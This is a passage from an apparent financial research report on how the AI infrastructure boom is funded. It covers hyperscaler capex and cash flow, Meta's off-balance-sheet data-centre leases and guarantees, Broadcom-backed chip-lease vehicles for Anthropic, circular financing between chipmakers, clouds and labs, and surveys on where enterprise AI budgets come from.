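New debt equaled only a third of capex in the later period. But it rose by $137 billion while capex rose by $265 billion, so the increase in debt was about half the increase in capex. Companies do not keep borrowed money separate from their other cash, and some of the debt paid for acquisitions or buybacks, so the firms' own cash may have covered more of the construction than the table suggests.

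The firms' own accounts support the same conclusion. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by $37.6 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, which covered 40% of the $94.8 billion growth in its capex. Alphabet's operating cash flow was $14.8 billion higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, which covered 22% of the $68.4 billion growth in its capex.

At first, the firms did not need outside capital for all of the uncovered spending, because they had surpluses to use up. Annual free cash flow across the four established firms fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion because capex rose by $147 billion more than operating cash flow did. The firms could cover that difference by cancelling buybacks and saving less, but they cannot cover a second such increase this way, because only $62.4 billion of annual free cash flow is left. Microsoft and Meta together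 generate more than that total, since Amazon's deficit is larger than Alphabet's surplus.

Combined figures make the firms look more self-sufficient than they are, because they offset some firms' shortfalls with Microsoft's surplus, which the others cannot spend. In the third quarter, the four firms were $26.1 billion short in total, but Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had to find $44.7 billion from savings or investors.

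Some of the firms' operating cash flow also comes from labs that spend investors' money. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, and Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera's *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026). Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $11 billion a year to Amazon before costs, which is small compared with operating cash flow of $168.3 billion. Revenue from labs will matter more if it makes up most of the growth that Jassy expects. Bank of America, using IMF data, estimates that AI companies have promised to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing power from the same hyperscalers that have invested in them, according to 金融界's *美银预测超大规模云厂商2027年自由现金流约负1310亿美元* (2026).

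### What banks and analysts project

Bank of America's longer projection covers eight companies: the five hyperscalers, SpaceX, and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. According to 许, the bank expects them to generate about $3.3 trillion of operating cash flow from 2026 to 2028 and spend $3.7 trillion on capex, including $2.9 trillion for AI. Operating cash flow would therefore cover almost 90% of capex, leaving a gap of $400 billion. That share is close to the upper end of the range that UBS estimated in late 2025.

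This gap is the difference between two very large numbers, so a small error in either changes it a great deal. If operating cash flow is 10% lower than Bank of America expects, the gap grows from $400 billion to $730 billion. If it is 10% higher, the gap shrinks to $70 billion. Capex forecasts differ by much more than 10%. In July, FactSet reported estimates of just over $900 billion for the five hyperscalers in the 2028 financial year, while S&P expects those five and SpaceX to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027.

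Bank of America's newer outlook, published in November, projects that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will fall from about $204 billion in 2025 to nearly zero in 2026 and minus $131 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four established firms will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. A shortfall of $131 billion would be 13% of that, or 10% of S&P's larger total. The two Bank of America projections are therefore broadly consistent, even if they cover different groups of companies.

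Other analysts expect a similar shortfall. Arete Research, a London firm, projected that capex would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, with a funding gap of $600 billion, as Saxena (2026) reported in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. S&P expects negative free cash flow for its six companies in both 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only by 2029. Bank of America's figures imply similar timing. It expects a total gap of about $300 billion through 2030, about $100 billion less than through 2028, so the companies would have to bring in more than they spend over 2029 and 2030 combined.

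The companies will need to raise far more than $300 billion. Dividends, buybacks and acquisitions would increase the gap through 2030 to $800 billion, and Bank of America puts their total need for outside financing at $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. One likely reason the total exceeds $800 billion is that companies with surpluses do not fund those with deficits. Companies also have to replace debt as it falls due, and many will want to hold more cash as their commitments grow. The 11% gap and the $1.5 trillion figure can therefore both come from the same forecast.

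### If investors stopped supplying money

The hyperscalers now use debt to help finance the boom, so Gourinchas's October 2025 remark that debt was not financing it no longer applies to them. UBS's estimate that operations paid for 80–90% of capex has held up better. Amazon, the weakest of the four established firms on this measure, paid for 80% of its capex from operations over the latest twelve months. The firms can also carry their debt. FactSet found that total debt at each of the hyperscalers except Oracle was about equal to one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or less.

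If Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could raise no new money and did not want to touch their savings, they would have to cut their combined capex of $162 billion by roughly $45 billion at third-quarter rates, or just over a quarter. The cut would be smaller over a full year, because Amazon collects so much cash in the fourth quarter. Alphabet could avoid a cut for some time by selling securities. None of the three would have to stop building, so it is still mostly true that established firms are paying for their current data centres with money they already had.

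The claim that established firms can fund AI from their own cash is much less accurate for what they plan to build next. The four firms expect to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026, nearly all of their operating cash flow. If that cash flow keeps growing by 23% a year, it will cover about $900 billion of capex in 2027. Capex of $1 trillion would leave them $100 billion short, and another 70% increase, to $1.24 trillion, would leave them about $340 billion short. They would need to make up the difference from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

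This supports part of the opposing view, that the boom needs outside capital. The hyperscalers cannot fund capex growth of 70% a year by themselves, and much of that growth depends on demand from the AI labs. Supporters of the opposing view usually point to the labs' losses instead, but these are small compared with the hyperscalers' cash flow. Without outside capital, the hyperscalers' capex could still grow by about 23% a year, which would be fast for almost any other industry. But the market supplied by Nvidia, the builders and the power companies would grow at a third of the rate they had become used to.

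## Borrowing and guarantees that headline cash figures leave out

Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure leaves out most of the cost of two large data-centre campuses being built for its use. Separate companies own the campuses and raise the money to build them. Meta will pay rent once the campuses open, and it has guaranteed much of their value in case it moves out. Other hyperscalers and two chipmakers have also promised to rent, buy or guarantee AI equipment. These promises let other companies borrow, so the hyperscalers' own bonds are only part of the debt funding the AI boom.

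### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a campus in Louisiana that Meta will rent from 2029. Meta (2025) put the cost at about $27 billion for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, a list that does not include chips. The financing worked as follows:

1. Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, formed a special-purpose vehicle to own the campus. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%.
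2. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings. The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the vehicle paid about $3 billion to Meta, which recovered part of what it had already spent.
3. Investors bought bonds to fund most of the construction. PIMCO, a large bond manager, was one of them, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion worth, according to Fortune (2025).
4. Meta agreed to manage construction and to rent the whole campus when it is ready.
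5. Meta's rent will then pay the bondholders.

The first lease lasts only four years and commits Meta to about $12.3 billion of rent. Meta has the option to renew for up to 20 years in total, which would cost about $62 billion at the same rent. A four-year lease is poor security for lenders who have put up most of the $27 billion.

Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. Telecomlive's *Meta’s backstop is linchpin for $26 billion AI data-center deal* reports that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic* reported that the bonds have traded in line with Meta's own debt.

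Meta also took on much of the construction risk. *Study*, from the investor's blog findvalue23, reports that Meta must pay full rent even if the campus is late, in return for later credits, and must cover any costs above 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the vehicle would bear only the first $1.35 billion of an overrun.

### Who pays if Meta no longer needs the campus

The guaranteed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The table shows the result, in billions of dollars, if Meta leaves after four years and the guaranteed amount has fallen to $24 billion by then.

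| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Total available to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 5 | 19 | 24 |

Meta's guarantee gives the vehicle $24 billion to repay its lenders, however little the campus is worth. Lenders lose money only if they are owed more than that, Meta cannot pay, or the guarantee's conditions are not met. Their risk therefore depends mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and much less on demand for AI. The vehicle's owners bear any fall in the campus's value down to $24 billion, and Meta bears any fall below that.

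In its accounts for the quarter to March 2026, Meta (2026) put its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion, far more than the campus will cost. This consists of $12.3 billion of rent, about $28 billion for the guarantee, $2.4 billion that Meta had already invested, and about $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute. The total is a ceiling, since Meta would have the use of the campus in return for the rent.

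Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable. It also keeps the vehicle's debt off its balance sheet, arguing that it does not control the most important decisions, such as finding new tenants or selling the buildings. Morgan Stanley pointed out in September 2026 that this judgement could change if a payment became more likely. The debt would then appear in Meta's accounts just as demand for data centres was weakening.

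In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a similar deal with BlackRock for a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds will own 80% of the campus and fund it partly with $12.5 billion of debt, and Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion. The day after the announcement, Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $784 million for the second quarter. If Meta had paid for the whole campus itself over two years, it would have needed an extra $1.75 billion a quarter.

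When an analyst asked about these obligations, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that the partnerships let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years and that the guarantee shrinks over time (Meta, 2026). This flexibility is worth most if Meta's needs fall while other companies' needs grow, because another tenant would take the campus and Meta would owe little or nothing. If demand for AI falls everywhere, the campus will be worth least when Meta wants to leave it.

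Counting outside investors' spending on the two campuses would change Meta's cash figures only modestly. If the builders spend evenly until the campuses open, the investors' 80% share comes to roughly $11 billion a year, or $2.75 billion a quarter. If Meta had paid that too, its operating cash flow would have covered about 87% of its third-quarter capex instead of 94%.

### Shadow borrowing

In March 2026, BIS economists called such arrangements "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work much like debt but mostly stay off the company's balance sheet.

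BIS mentions three ways trouble could spread. A vehicle may be unable to refinance its debt when it falls due, private credit funds may stop lending in a downturn, and hyperscalers may have to pay out on guarantees. Insurers also hold some of this debt, and banks provide the vehicles with credit lines, so a loss could reach financial firms that have never bought a hyperscaler's bonds.

Some borrowers can offer lenders only a customer's contract, which is weaker than a guarantee. CoreWeave, a neocloud, borrows separately against groups of contracts. One of its loans covers 90% of equipment costs for one group, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75% for another, reportedly with OpenAI (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). With the loan, each dollar of CoreWeave's own money therefore buys $10 of equipment for the first group and $4 for the second.

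In November 2026, CoreWeave was preparing another loan at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, reportedly backed by chips and a contract with Meta. Cape Fear Advisors note that the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. CoreWeave's lenders therefore take a risk that Hyperion's bondholders mostly avoid, because Meta has to pay Hyperion's rent even if the building is late.

### Why $3.1 trillion of commitments is not $3.1 trillion of debt

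Morgan Stanley counted more than $3.1 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments and guarantees at the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom by September 2026. About $1.1 trillion was rent on leases that had not begun and $1.7 trillion was promises to buy goods and services, leaving roughly $0.3 trillion for guarantees and other support. By comparison, the hyperscalers had $770 billion of debt and lease liabilities on their balance sheets.

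The total grew by $1.3 trillion in three months, according to 许. The lease portion has also grown quickly. PIMCO (2026) counted $675 billion of leases not yet on the hyperscalers' balance sheets at the end of February and $822 billion a few months later. Morgan Stanley's September figures break down as follows.

| Firm | Rent on leases not yet begun ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 329 |
| Meta | 279 |
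| Oracle | 261 |
| Amazon | 137 |
| Alphabet | 85 |

Microsoft has the largest total even though it is the only one of the four established firms with positive free cash flow. Its surplus shows it can pay for what it is building now, but is a poor guide to the rent it will owe later.

These commitments differ from debt. A borrower has already received the money it owes, but a company that has ordered chips or leased an unfinished building is still waiting for them. It usually doesn't have to pay if the supplier fails to deliver.

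The lease total also adds up future payments without discounting them, so a dollar due in 15 years counts as much as one due tomorrow. If the firms paid the $1.1 trillion evenly over 15 years, the payments would be worth about $760 billion today at a 5% interest rate, and less if they started several years from now.

Much of the $1.7 trillion is future capex that the firms have already agreed to. Meta had $237.7 billion of non-cancelable commitments in March 2026, with about $90 billion due by the end of 2027. When Meta pays for the servers in that total, the payment will count as capex. Adding purchase commitments to capex forecasts therefore counts some of the same money twice.

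Different companies' commitments can also overlap. Broadcom had promised to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mainly for inventory (Broadcom, 2026). If Broadcom orders parts for a chip that Google has ordered from it, both orders count towards the combined total.

The commitments are still a burden because most of them remain if demand falls. Morgan Stanley warned that hyperscalers might have to pay for capacity they do not need, or renegotiate, if supply catches up with demand sooner than they expect. Suppliers and landlords also use the commitments to raise loans, so the commitments often support debt that appears in another company's accounts.

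Accounting choices can also change the headline figures. Microsoft recently extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease now covers 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so it may no longer count as a purchase on credit. Morgan Stanley says the change moved many leases into a category that Microsoft leaves out of its reported capex, although Microsoft still pays rent on them.

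Oracle also gets money from its customers, who paid it $4.6 billion in advance for capex in a single quarter. Oracle records these payments as revenue it has yet to earn, but it has to record interest on them, at a rate that Morgan Stanley thinks is close to the 6.9% to 7.9% yield on Oracle's long-term bonds.

### What private lenders charge AI companies

Private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies by January 2026, up from almost nothing about a decade earlier. This was nearly 8% of all their loans. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the terms were close to those for other borrowers.

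| | AI-related companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $169 million | $90 million |
| Secured loans | 46% | 48% |
| Average length | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Interest above the benchmark | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |

Lenders seem to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, judging by the interest rates they charge, even though share prices suggest that investors expect AI companies to earn far more than other firms. Very profitable companies should be able to repay loans more easily, so one might expect them to borrow at lower rates. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much.

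Ordinary interest rates and high share prices can both be right if AI companies fail as often as others but earn much more when they succeed. A lender gets the same interest whether a company just survives or grows a hundredfold, so only the chance of failure matters to it. Comparing interest rates with share prices therefore gives a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that either market is wrong.

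The data also include loans to companies in "big data" and cloud technology, and the average loan is less than 1% of Hyperion's cost, so they are weak evidence of whether lenders have priced the debt for a $27 billion campus correctly.

The average fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI-related companies, which limits the damage a wave of defaults could do. But private lending has since grown quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues expected the total to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, AI-related borrowers raised $256 billion through private credit and other non-public loans, according to Bank of America figures that 许 reported. Although this figure covers a wider category, it is larger than the whole stock of private credit loans in the January study.

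### How chipmakers guarantee their customers' debt

Unlike Meta, Anthropic can't offer lenders decades of profits, so it relied on Broadcom's credit rating in a June 2026 deal. A special-purpose vehicle raised about $35 billion to buy AI chips that Broadcom helps Google develop, and to lease them to Anthropic. The investment firm Apollo led the deal, and Quartz (2026) gives the terms of the debt.

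| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The gap between the last two rates is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion of A2 notes. The guarantee doesn't account for all of this, because the B notes also rank lower for repayment and would carry a higher rate anyway.

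If Anthropic stops paying rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips. Suppose the vehicle still owes $25 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes, and the chips fetch $12 billion. The A noteholders get the $12 billion, Broadcom pays them the remaining $13 billion, and the B noteholders get nothing. The vehicle's owner, a unit of Apollo, loses the $800 million it put in.

In its accounts, Broadcom put its maximum exposure under a June agreement of this kind at $29 billion. It could reduce any loss by taking over the lease. Its operating income was $10.8 billion in the quarter to early May, so even the maximum loss would equal less than nine months of operating income at that rate.

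The loss would probably come at a bad time for Broadcom. Anthropic is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI has collapsed, and that collapse would also lower the resale price of the chips and cut Broadcom's sales to everyone else. An ordinary guarantor would still have income from its own business, but Broadcom's business depends on the same customers.

Broadcom went much further in October, when it agreed to support part of a $63 billion vehicle that will lease chips to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Bank of America estimates that Broadcom's guarantees could peak at about $370 billion in mid-2029 if the programme grows to 20 gigawatts. That is more than eight times Broadcom's annual operating income at the early 2026 rate, although the company expects its AI sales to double in each of the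 next two years.

Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts that the company was helping its two leading lab customers bridge the gap between their cash flow and the up-front investments they need to make, SiliconANGLE reported. Because of the guarantee, insurers and banks that might never lend directly to a lab can supply the money.

Nvidia offers similar support. It guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue for six years, which gives their lenders the kind of assurance a hyperscaler's contract would otherwise provide. It also backs OpenAI's lease on a site in Ohio, worth on the order of $100 billion, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Nvidia supplies the site's chips.

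### How the same money can count several times

Guarantees bring in money from outside lenders, while in circular financing a supplier provides the money itself. This makes the boom look bigger than it is. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab pays all of it to a cloud provider for computing power, and the cloud provider buys $6 billion of chips from the chipmaker. The table shows the flows in billions of dollars.

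| Company | Cash in | Cash out | Change in cash | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 6 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Lab | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud provider | 10 | 6 | +4 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 26 | 0 | 16 |

The payments total $26 billion, and the companies report combined sales of $16 billion, but no money has come from outside the group. The only net transfer is $4 billion from the chipmaker to the cloud provider.

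The payments bought real assets. The cloud provider has chips, the lab has a trained model, and the chipmaker owns part of the lab. If customers then pay the lab $12 billion to use the model, the investment was a good one. If they don't, the chipmaker's shares in the lab lose their value, and the lab cannot buy more computing power without more funding. Both suppliers' sales then fall, even though neither has lost a customer from outside the group.

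The chipmaker's investment paid for everything, but an analyst who saw only the cloud provider's accounts would conclude that the provider had paid for the chips out of its own cash flow and had $4 billion left, before running costs.

### How much cloud revenue depends on labs

Real deals resemble this example, but suppliers have invested much less in labs than labs have promised to spend with them. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Yicai reports that Microsoft owns 27% of the company. The table uses these and earlier figures to compare investments with promised purchases, in billions of dollars.

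| Supplier and lab | Invested | Promised purchases | Invested as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 13 | 250 | 5% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | 50 | 138 | 36% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 18 | 110 | 16% |
| Total | 81 | 498 | 16% |

Even if the labs spent every dollar of these investments with the company that provided it, they would still need to get the other $417 billion from customers, other investors or lenders. The table leaves out Alphabet, which also owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips. It also leaves out Nvidia, whose $30 billion investment in OpenAI returns to Nvidia mostly through the cloud providers that buy its chips.

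The labs' spending also gives a rough idea of how much the cloud business depends on them. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter, and Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Together, that equals about a sixth of the $110 billion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned from their cloud businesses in the third quarter. Anthropic's bill has probably grown since, but part of the labs' spending goes to Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds instead of those three companies.

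Investors pay for only part of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing. Anthropic's revenue was twice its computing bill in the second quarter, while OpenAI's losses were about half of its costs in the third. If investors cover the same share of OpenAI's computing bill, they supply about $6.5 billion a quarter, or 6% of the combined cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three companies could lose that much without serious trouble.

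Their growth depends on labs much more. Amazon expects cloud revenue to rise by more than 40% in 2027, or about $74 billion. Its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, spread evenly over their terms, are worth about $28 billion a year, or 38% of that increase. Amazon already receives some of this revenue, so the labs' share of the growth may be smaller. But if the customers it is building data centres for cannot pay, Amazon will find out only after it has spent the money.

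Grogan argues that an investor that also sells computing power to a lab has no reason to press the lab to spend less, and that each new funding round starts from a price that investor helped to set. By February 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions because the shares had no market price.

The point about weak pressure to save money is a good one and fits Jensen's argument about managers who can spend without persuading outsiders. Later events have weakened the point about prices. In November 2026, investors who were not Anthropic's suppliers could buy its shares on the open market, and they valued it at $1.75 trillion, more than four times its February valuation. Amazon did not set that price, though the investors may be too optimistic.

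### The defence of these deals

Jamison (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues in *Is AI a Circular Money Machine?* that links between AI companies are a sensible way to manage risk. Nobody yet knows whether chips, data, models or applications will earn the most, so a company that owns part of several businesses is less likely to miss out. Antitrust regulators would probably have blocked full mergers, so partial stakes are the practical way for the companies to work closely together. Jamison adds that firms were paying for most AI investment from their own cash flow, not debt.

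That last point still holds for the established firms' own capex, but not for the construction that special-purpose vehicles pay for. Even for their own capex, operating cash flow no longer covers all of it at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. The argument about sharing risk describes Microsoft's stake in OpenAI well, since Microsoft gains if the lab succeeds and can lose no more than it invested. It fits Broadcom's guarantees less well, because they concentrate risk in Broadcom. Broadcom profits from selling the chips, but if Anthropic fails, Broadcom loses a customer and up to $29 billion on the June deal alone.

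UBS offers a more precise defence, putting Nvidia's deals at about 5% of projected pretax earnings, against a late-1990s figure of 120%. Nvidia still looks safe by this standard. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI equals about 11% of its annualized latest quarterly net income, and adding the whole Ohio lease would bring the total to about 50%.

Broadcom fails the same test. If it backs about 87% of the October deal, as it did with the June one, its new guarantee will be worth $55 billion. Together with the earlier $29 billion, that would be almost twice its annual operating income at the early 2026 rate.

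A guarantee is a smaller risk than a loan of the same size, because Broadcom pays only if the lab defaults, and then only the debt that selling the chips doesn't cover. If the chips sold for half of what the vehicles owed, Broadcom would pay about one year's operating income. The two guarantees also may not reach their maximums at the same time. But UBS's comparison covered a few deals by one supplier in 2025, before guarantees became a common way to finance chips, so it no longer shows that supplier financing is small everywhere.

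PIMCO is more cautious, although it has lent to Hyperion. It argues that demand financed by suppliers can sustain a boom for a while, but that only customers willing to pay for AI can justify the investment. It still considers the strongest hyperscalers to be in far better shape than telecom companies were at a similar stage of their boom. Tobias Adrian, an adviser to the head of the IMF, worries more about the links between companies, because one company's losses could spread quickly to the others.

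### Whose money it is

A company's cash-flow statement shows who paid for a data centre, but in these deals a different company often bears the loss.

| Arrangement | Who provides most of the cash | Who bears most of the loss if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler builds with its own cash | The hyperscaler | Its shareholders |
| Meta rents Hyperion | Bond investors and Blue Owl's funds | Meta, through rent and its guarantee |
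| Anthropic leases chips | Insurers, banks and investment funds | Broadcom, after the B noteholders |
| A cloud provider invests in a lab | The cloud provider | The cloud provider's shareholders |

Hyperion counts as outside capital because lenders supply the cash, but Meta's shareholders carry most of the risk, much as if Meta had sold bonds and built the campus itself. Microsoft invests its own money in OpenAI, but OpenAI records it as money raised from investors, and some of it returns to Microsoft as cloud revenue.

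This weakens both main views of how AI is funded. People who say established firms pay for the boom themselves undercount outside capital by leaving out the lenders who rely on those firms' promises. Some of the AI labs' investors and guarantors are the same established firms and their suppliers, so people who say the labs depend on outside capital can overcount it.

The guarantees also make the boom more sensitive to the financial health of a few companies. In ordinary times, guarantees from Meta and Broadcom protect lenders and keep borrowing cheap. But if lenders began to doubt that Broadcom could honor its guarantees, every loan it had backed would lose value at once, and even labs that had never missed a payment would find it harder to lease more chips.

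## Whether customers pay for AI from existing budgets or new ones

Customers have to pay back the money spent on a data centre, whoever puts it up, and much of it has to come from businesses that use AI. A business can pay for AI by spending less on other technology or staff, or by spending more in total and accepting lower profits until AI brings in extra revenue.

Companies usually call extra AI spending a new budget, but the money is new only to the department that receives it. If a firm with $1 billion in revenue and $900 million in costs adds a $10 million AI budget, its profit falls from $100 million to $90 million unless AI raises sales or cuts other costs. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 professionals and business leaders, AI's productivity gains had not yet reached operating profit at most companies (Estrada, 2026). Shareholders in those companies are still paying for any new AI budget.

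### What companies say about their AI budgets

The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 technology executives in May and June 2025. The executives expected AI investment to grow by more than 35% in a year, in what Gartner called "a very constrained IT budget environment". Many people infer from this that other technology spending is shrinking.

A smaller survey by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets seems to suggest the opposite. Of 117 IT leaders, 90% were creating new, dedicated AI budgets for 2026, up from 85% a year earlier. These figures don't show that total IT budgets are growing, because a company can create a $5 million AI budget and cut its software budget by the same amount. Efficiency Playbook's *Organizations Signal Willingness to Pay for AI in 2026* nevertheless concludes that this spending expands IT budgets.

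The consultancy BCG (2026) asked 2,360 executives how much their organisations expected to invest in AI in 2026. The answers averaged about 1.7% of revenue, up from 0.8% in 2025. BCG says companies are drawing on budgets "beyond the tech pool", which could mean either extra spending or cuts outside the IT department.

Much of that 1.7% will not be spent on data centres, because BCG's definition includes training, hiring and outside advisers. The roughly 70% of chief executives whom BCG calls Pragmatists spend 27% of their AI budgets on retraining staff. The most enthusiastic 15% put about 60% into retraining and about 60% into AI agents, so either the categories overlap or the answers are imprecise.

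### Where the extra money comes from

Four surveys from 2026 addressed this question more directly. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 400 US decision-makers who control more than $4 billion of AI spending and asked which budgets their additional AI dollars came from. Bajarin put a similar question to a panel of chief information and technology officers in *The E/AI Index* (2026). Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) covers 100 technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) covers 150 decision-makers surveyed for the venture firm Madrona.

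| Survey | Unit | New money | Existing budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, reported by SaaStr | Added AI dollars | 55% | 22% from software, about 23% from labour and other budgets |
| Bajarin | Added AI dollars | 28% | 72% from software, services, staff and other budgets |
| Battery Ventures | Companies | 21% use only new money | 46% use a mix, 32% only reallocate |
| Fu and colleagues | Companies | 45% have a new AI budget | 23% took money from staffing, 19% from software |

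The first two surveys disagree partly because they define new money differently. Bajarin counts only growth in the IT budget as new. If a marketing department gets an extra $1 million and spends it on AI, Menlo's respondents would probably call the money new, while Bajarin would count it as coming from elsewhere in the company.

A few heavy users may also have raised Menlo's figure. Companies in its survey spent, on average, about 2.5 times what they had planned to spend on AI, but the median company spent only 1.2 times its plan. A company that spends 2.5 times its plan can hardly take the extra money from software contracts it has already signed, so it has to find new money.

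Data Centre Solutions' *Converting tech budgets into business value* describes another survey, in which respondents expected 67% of AI funding to come from existing budgets, close to Bajarin's 72%. Menlo, Battery and Madrona all invest in AI companies and gain if AI looks like a growing market, though Battery's results give little support to the idea that most of the money is new. This evidence suggests that between a quarter and just over half of additional AI spending is new money.

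The dollar amounts are less certain. Menlo estimates that companies will spend $176.8 billion on AI in 2026, up from $33 billion. If its percentages hold for the whole increase, about $79 billion is new money, $32 billion comes from software budgets and $33 billion from labour and other budgets. But *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that published estimates for 2025 differ about fortyfold, from Menlo's earlier figure of $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion. Dubach's own count, based on supplier disclosures, is $63 billion to $73 billion worldwide.

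### Does fast AI growth force other cuts?

Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) expects IT budgets to grow by 3.7% in 2027 and funding for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to grow by 31.8%. Whether something else has to shrink depends on how much of the budget AI already takes:

growth left for everything else = budget growth − (AI's share × AI growth)

The table assumes that all AI spending grows as fast as spending on agents.

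| AI's share of the IT budget | Points of budget growth AI uses | Points left | Change in all other IT spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.1 | +2.2% |
| 9% | 2.9 | 0.8 | +0.9% |
| 11.6% | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | −2.7 | −3.3% |

If AI takes 5% of a company's budget, a 38% rise in AI funding uses 1.9 percentage points of budget growth. If the total budget grows by about 4%, spending on everything else can still grow by 2.2%. A company that has just started buying AI can therefore increase its AI funding quickly without cutting other items, although that 2.2% may still be a cut after inflation.

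Bajarin estimates that AI averages roughly 9% of IT spending. At Gartner's growth rates, a company that starts there would reach 11.6% in about a year. Above that break-even share, other technology spending has to fall unless the budget grows faster. A company that starts at 5% would get there in about three and a half years.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 401 marketing chiefs and found that AI took 15.3% of their budgets, which were effectively flat. When a budget doesn't grow, any increase in AI spending comes out of agencies, advertising, staff or other software.

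### What has happened to software sales

Menlo estimates that AI slowed the growth of subscription software, a market of more than $600 billion, from about 13% to 11% a year. That is roughly $12 billion in sales that software companies would otherwise have made. Their sales still grew, so most of the displacement so far has come from smaller increases in spending rather than cancelled contracts.

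The estimate may not be independent evidence. Menlo also calculates that $12.6 billion, about 2% of the market, moved from software budgets to new AI companies, and the two figures match so closely that one may come from the other. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr offers some support, reporting that among listed software companies, products priced per user, such as sales and marketing tools, slowed the most. But a company that hires fewer people also needs fewer software licences, whether or not it buys any AI.

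More than half of the money that left software budgets, 13 of Menlo's 22 percentage points, went back to established software companies that had turned their existing licences into AI products. ServiceNow receives 91% of AI spending on software for IT departments. A customer who pays ServiceNow for AI instead of ordinary licences has reallocated its budget, but only the part of that payment that ServiceNow spends on models and computing helps repay the cost of a data centre.

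Customers plan more drastic changes than they have made. In a survey of more than 200 US IT executives by the investment firm Recognize, 55% planned to replace commercial software with AI-written applications, according to CIO&Leader's *85% of surveyed US IT Executives expect IT budgets to rise*. But Menlo found little evidence that companies were replacing the core systems that hold their customer, staff and financial records.

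Shorter contracts may make larger cuts possible later. Battery's respondents said 64% of their contracts had historically lasted more than two years, compared with 29% now. A company that signs for 18 months can move the money to AI sooner than one that signs for three years.

Consultants and outsourcing firms may lose money before software companies do. Bajarin's panel reported lower spending on outside services and slower hiring before any large reduction in headcount.

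### Whether companies cut staff to pay for AI

Some companies say they pay for AI with money that would have gone to salaries. Lemkin writes that SaaStr funded its AI agents with the salaries of employees who left and were not replaced, and that it now runs with three people and more than 20 agents. SaaStr is tiny and earns its money from the software industry, so we can learn little from it about a bank or a hospital. Among larger companies, 9% of Battery's respondents funded AI only from headcount budgets, and 23% of Madrona's had moved money from hiring or staffing.

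Gartner (2026) surveyed more than 300 finance leaders in October 2025 and found that average growth in human resources budgets would fall from 2.4% in 2025 to 0.7% in 2026, which it attributed to reduced hiring and efficiency gains from AI. Three quarters of the leaders planned to raise technology budgets. They also expected average pay rises of 4.5%, down from 5.4% in 2025 and 6.1% in 2024, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026).

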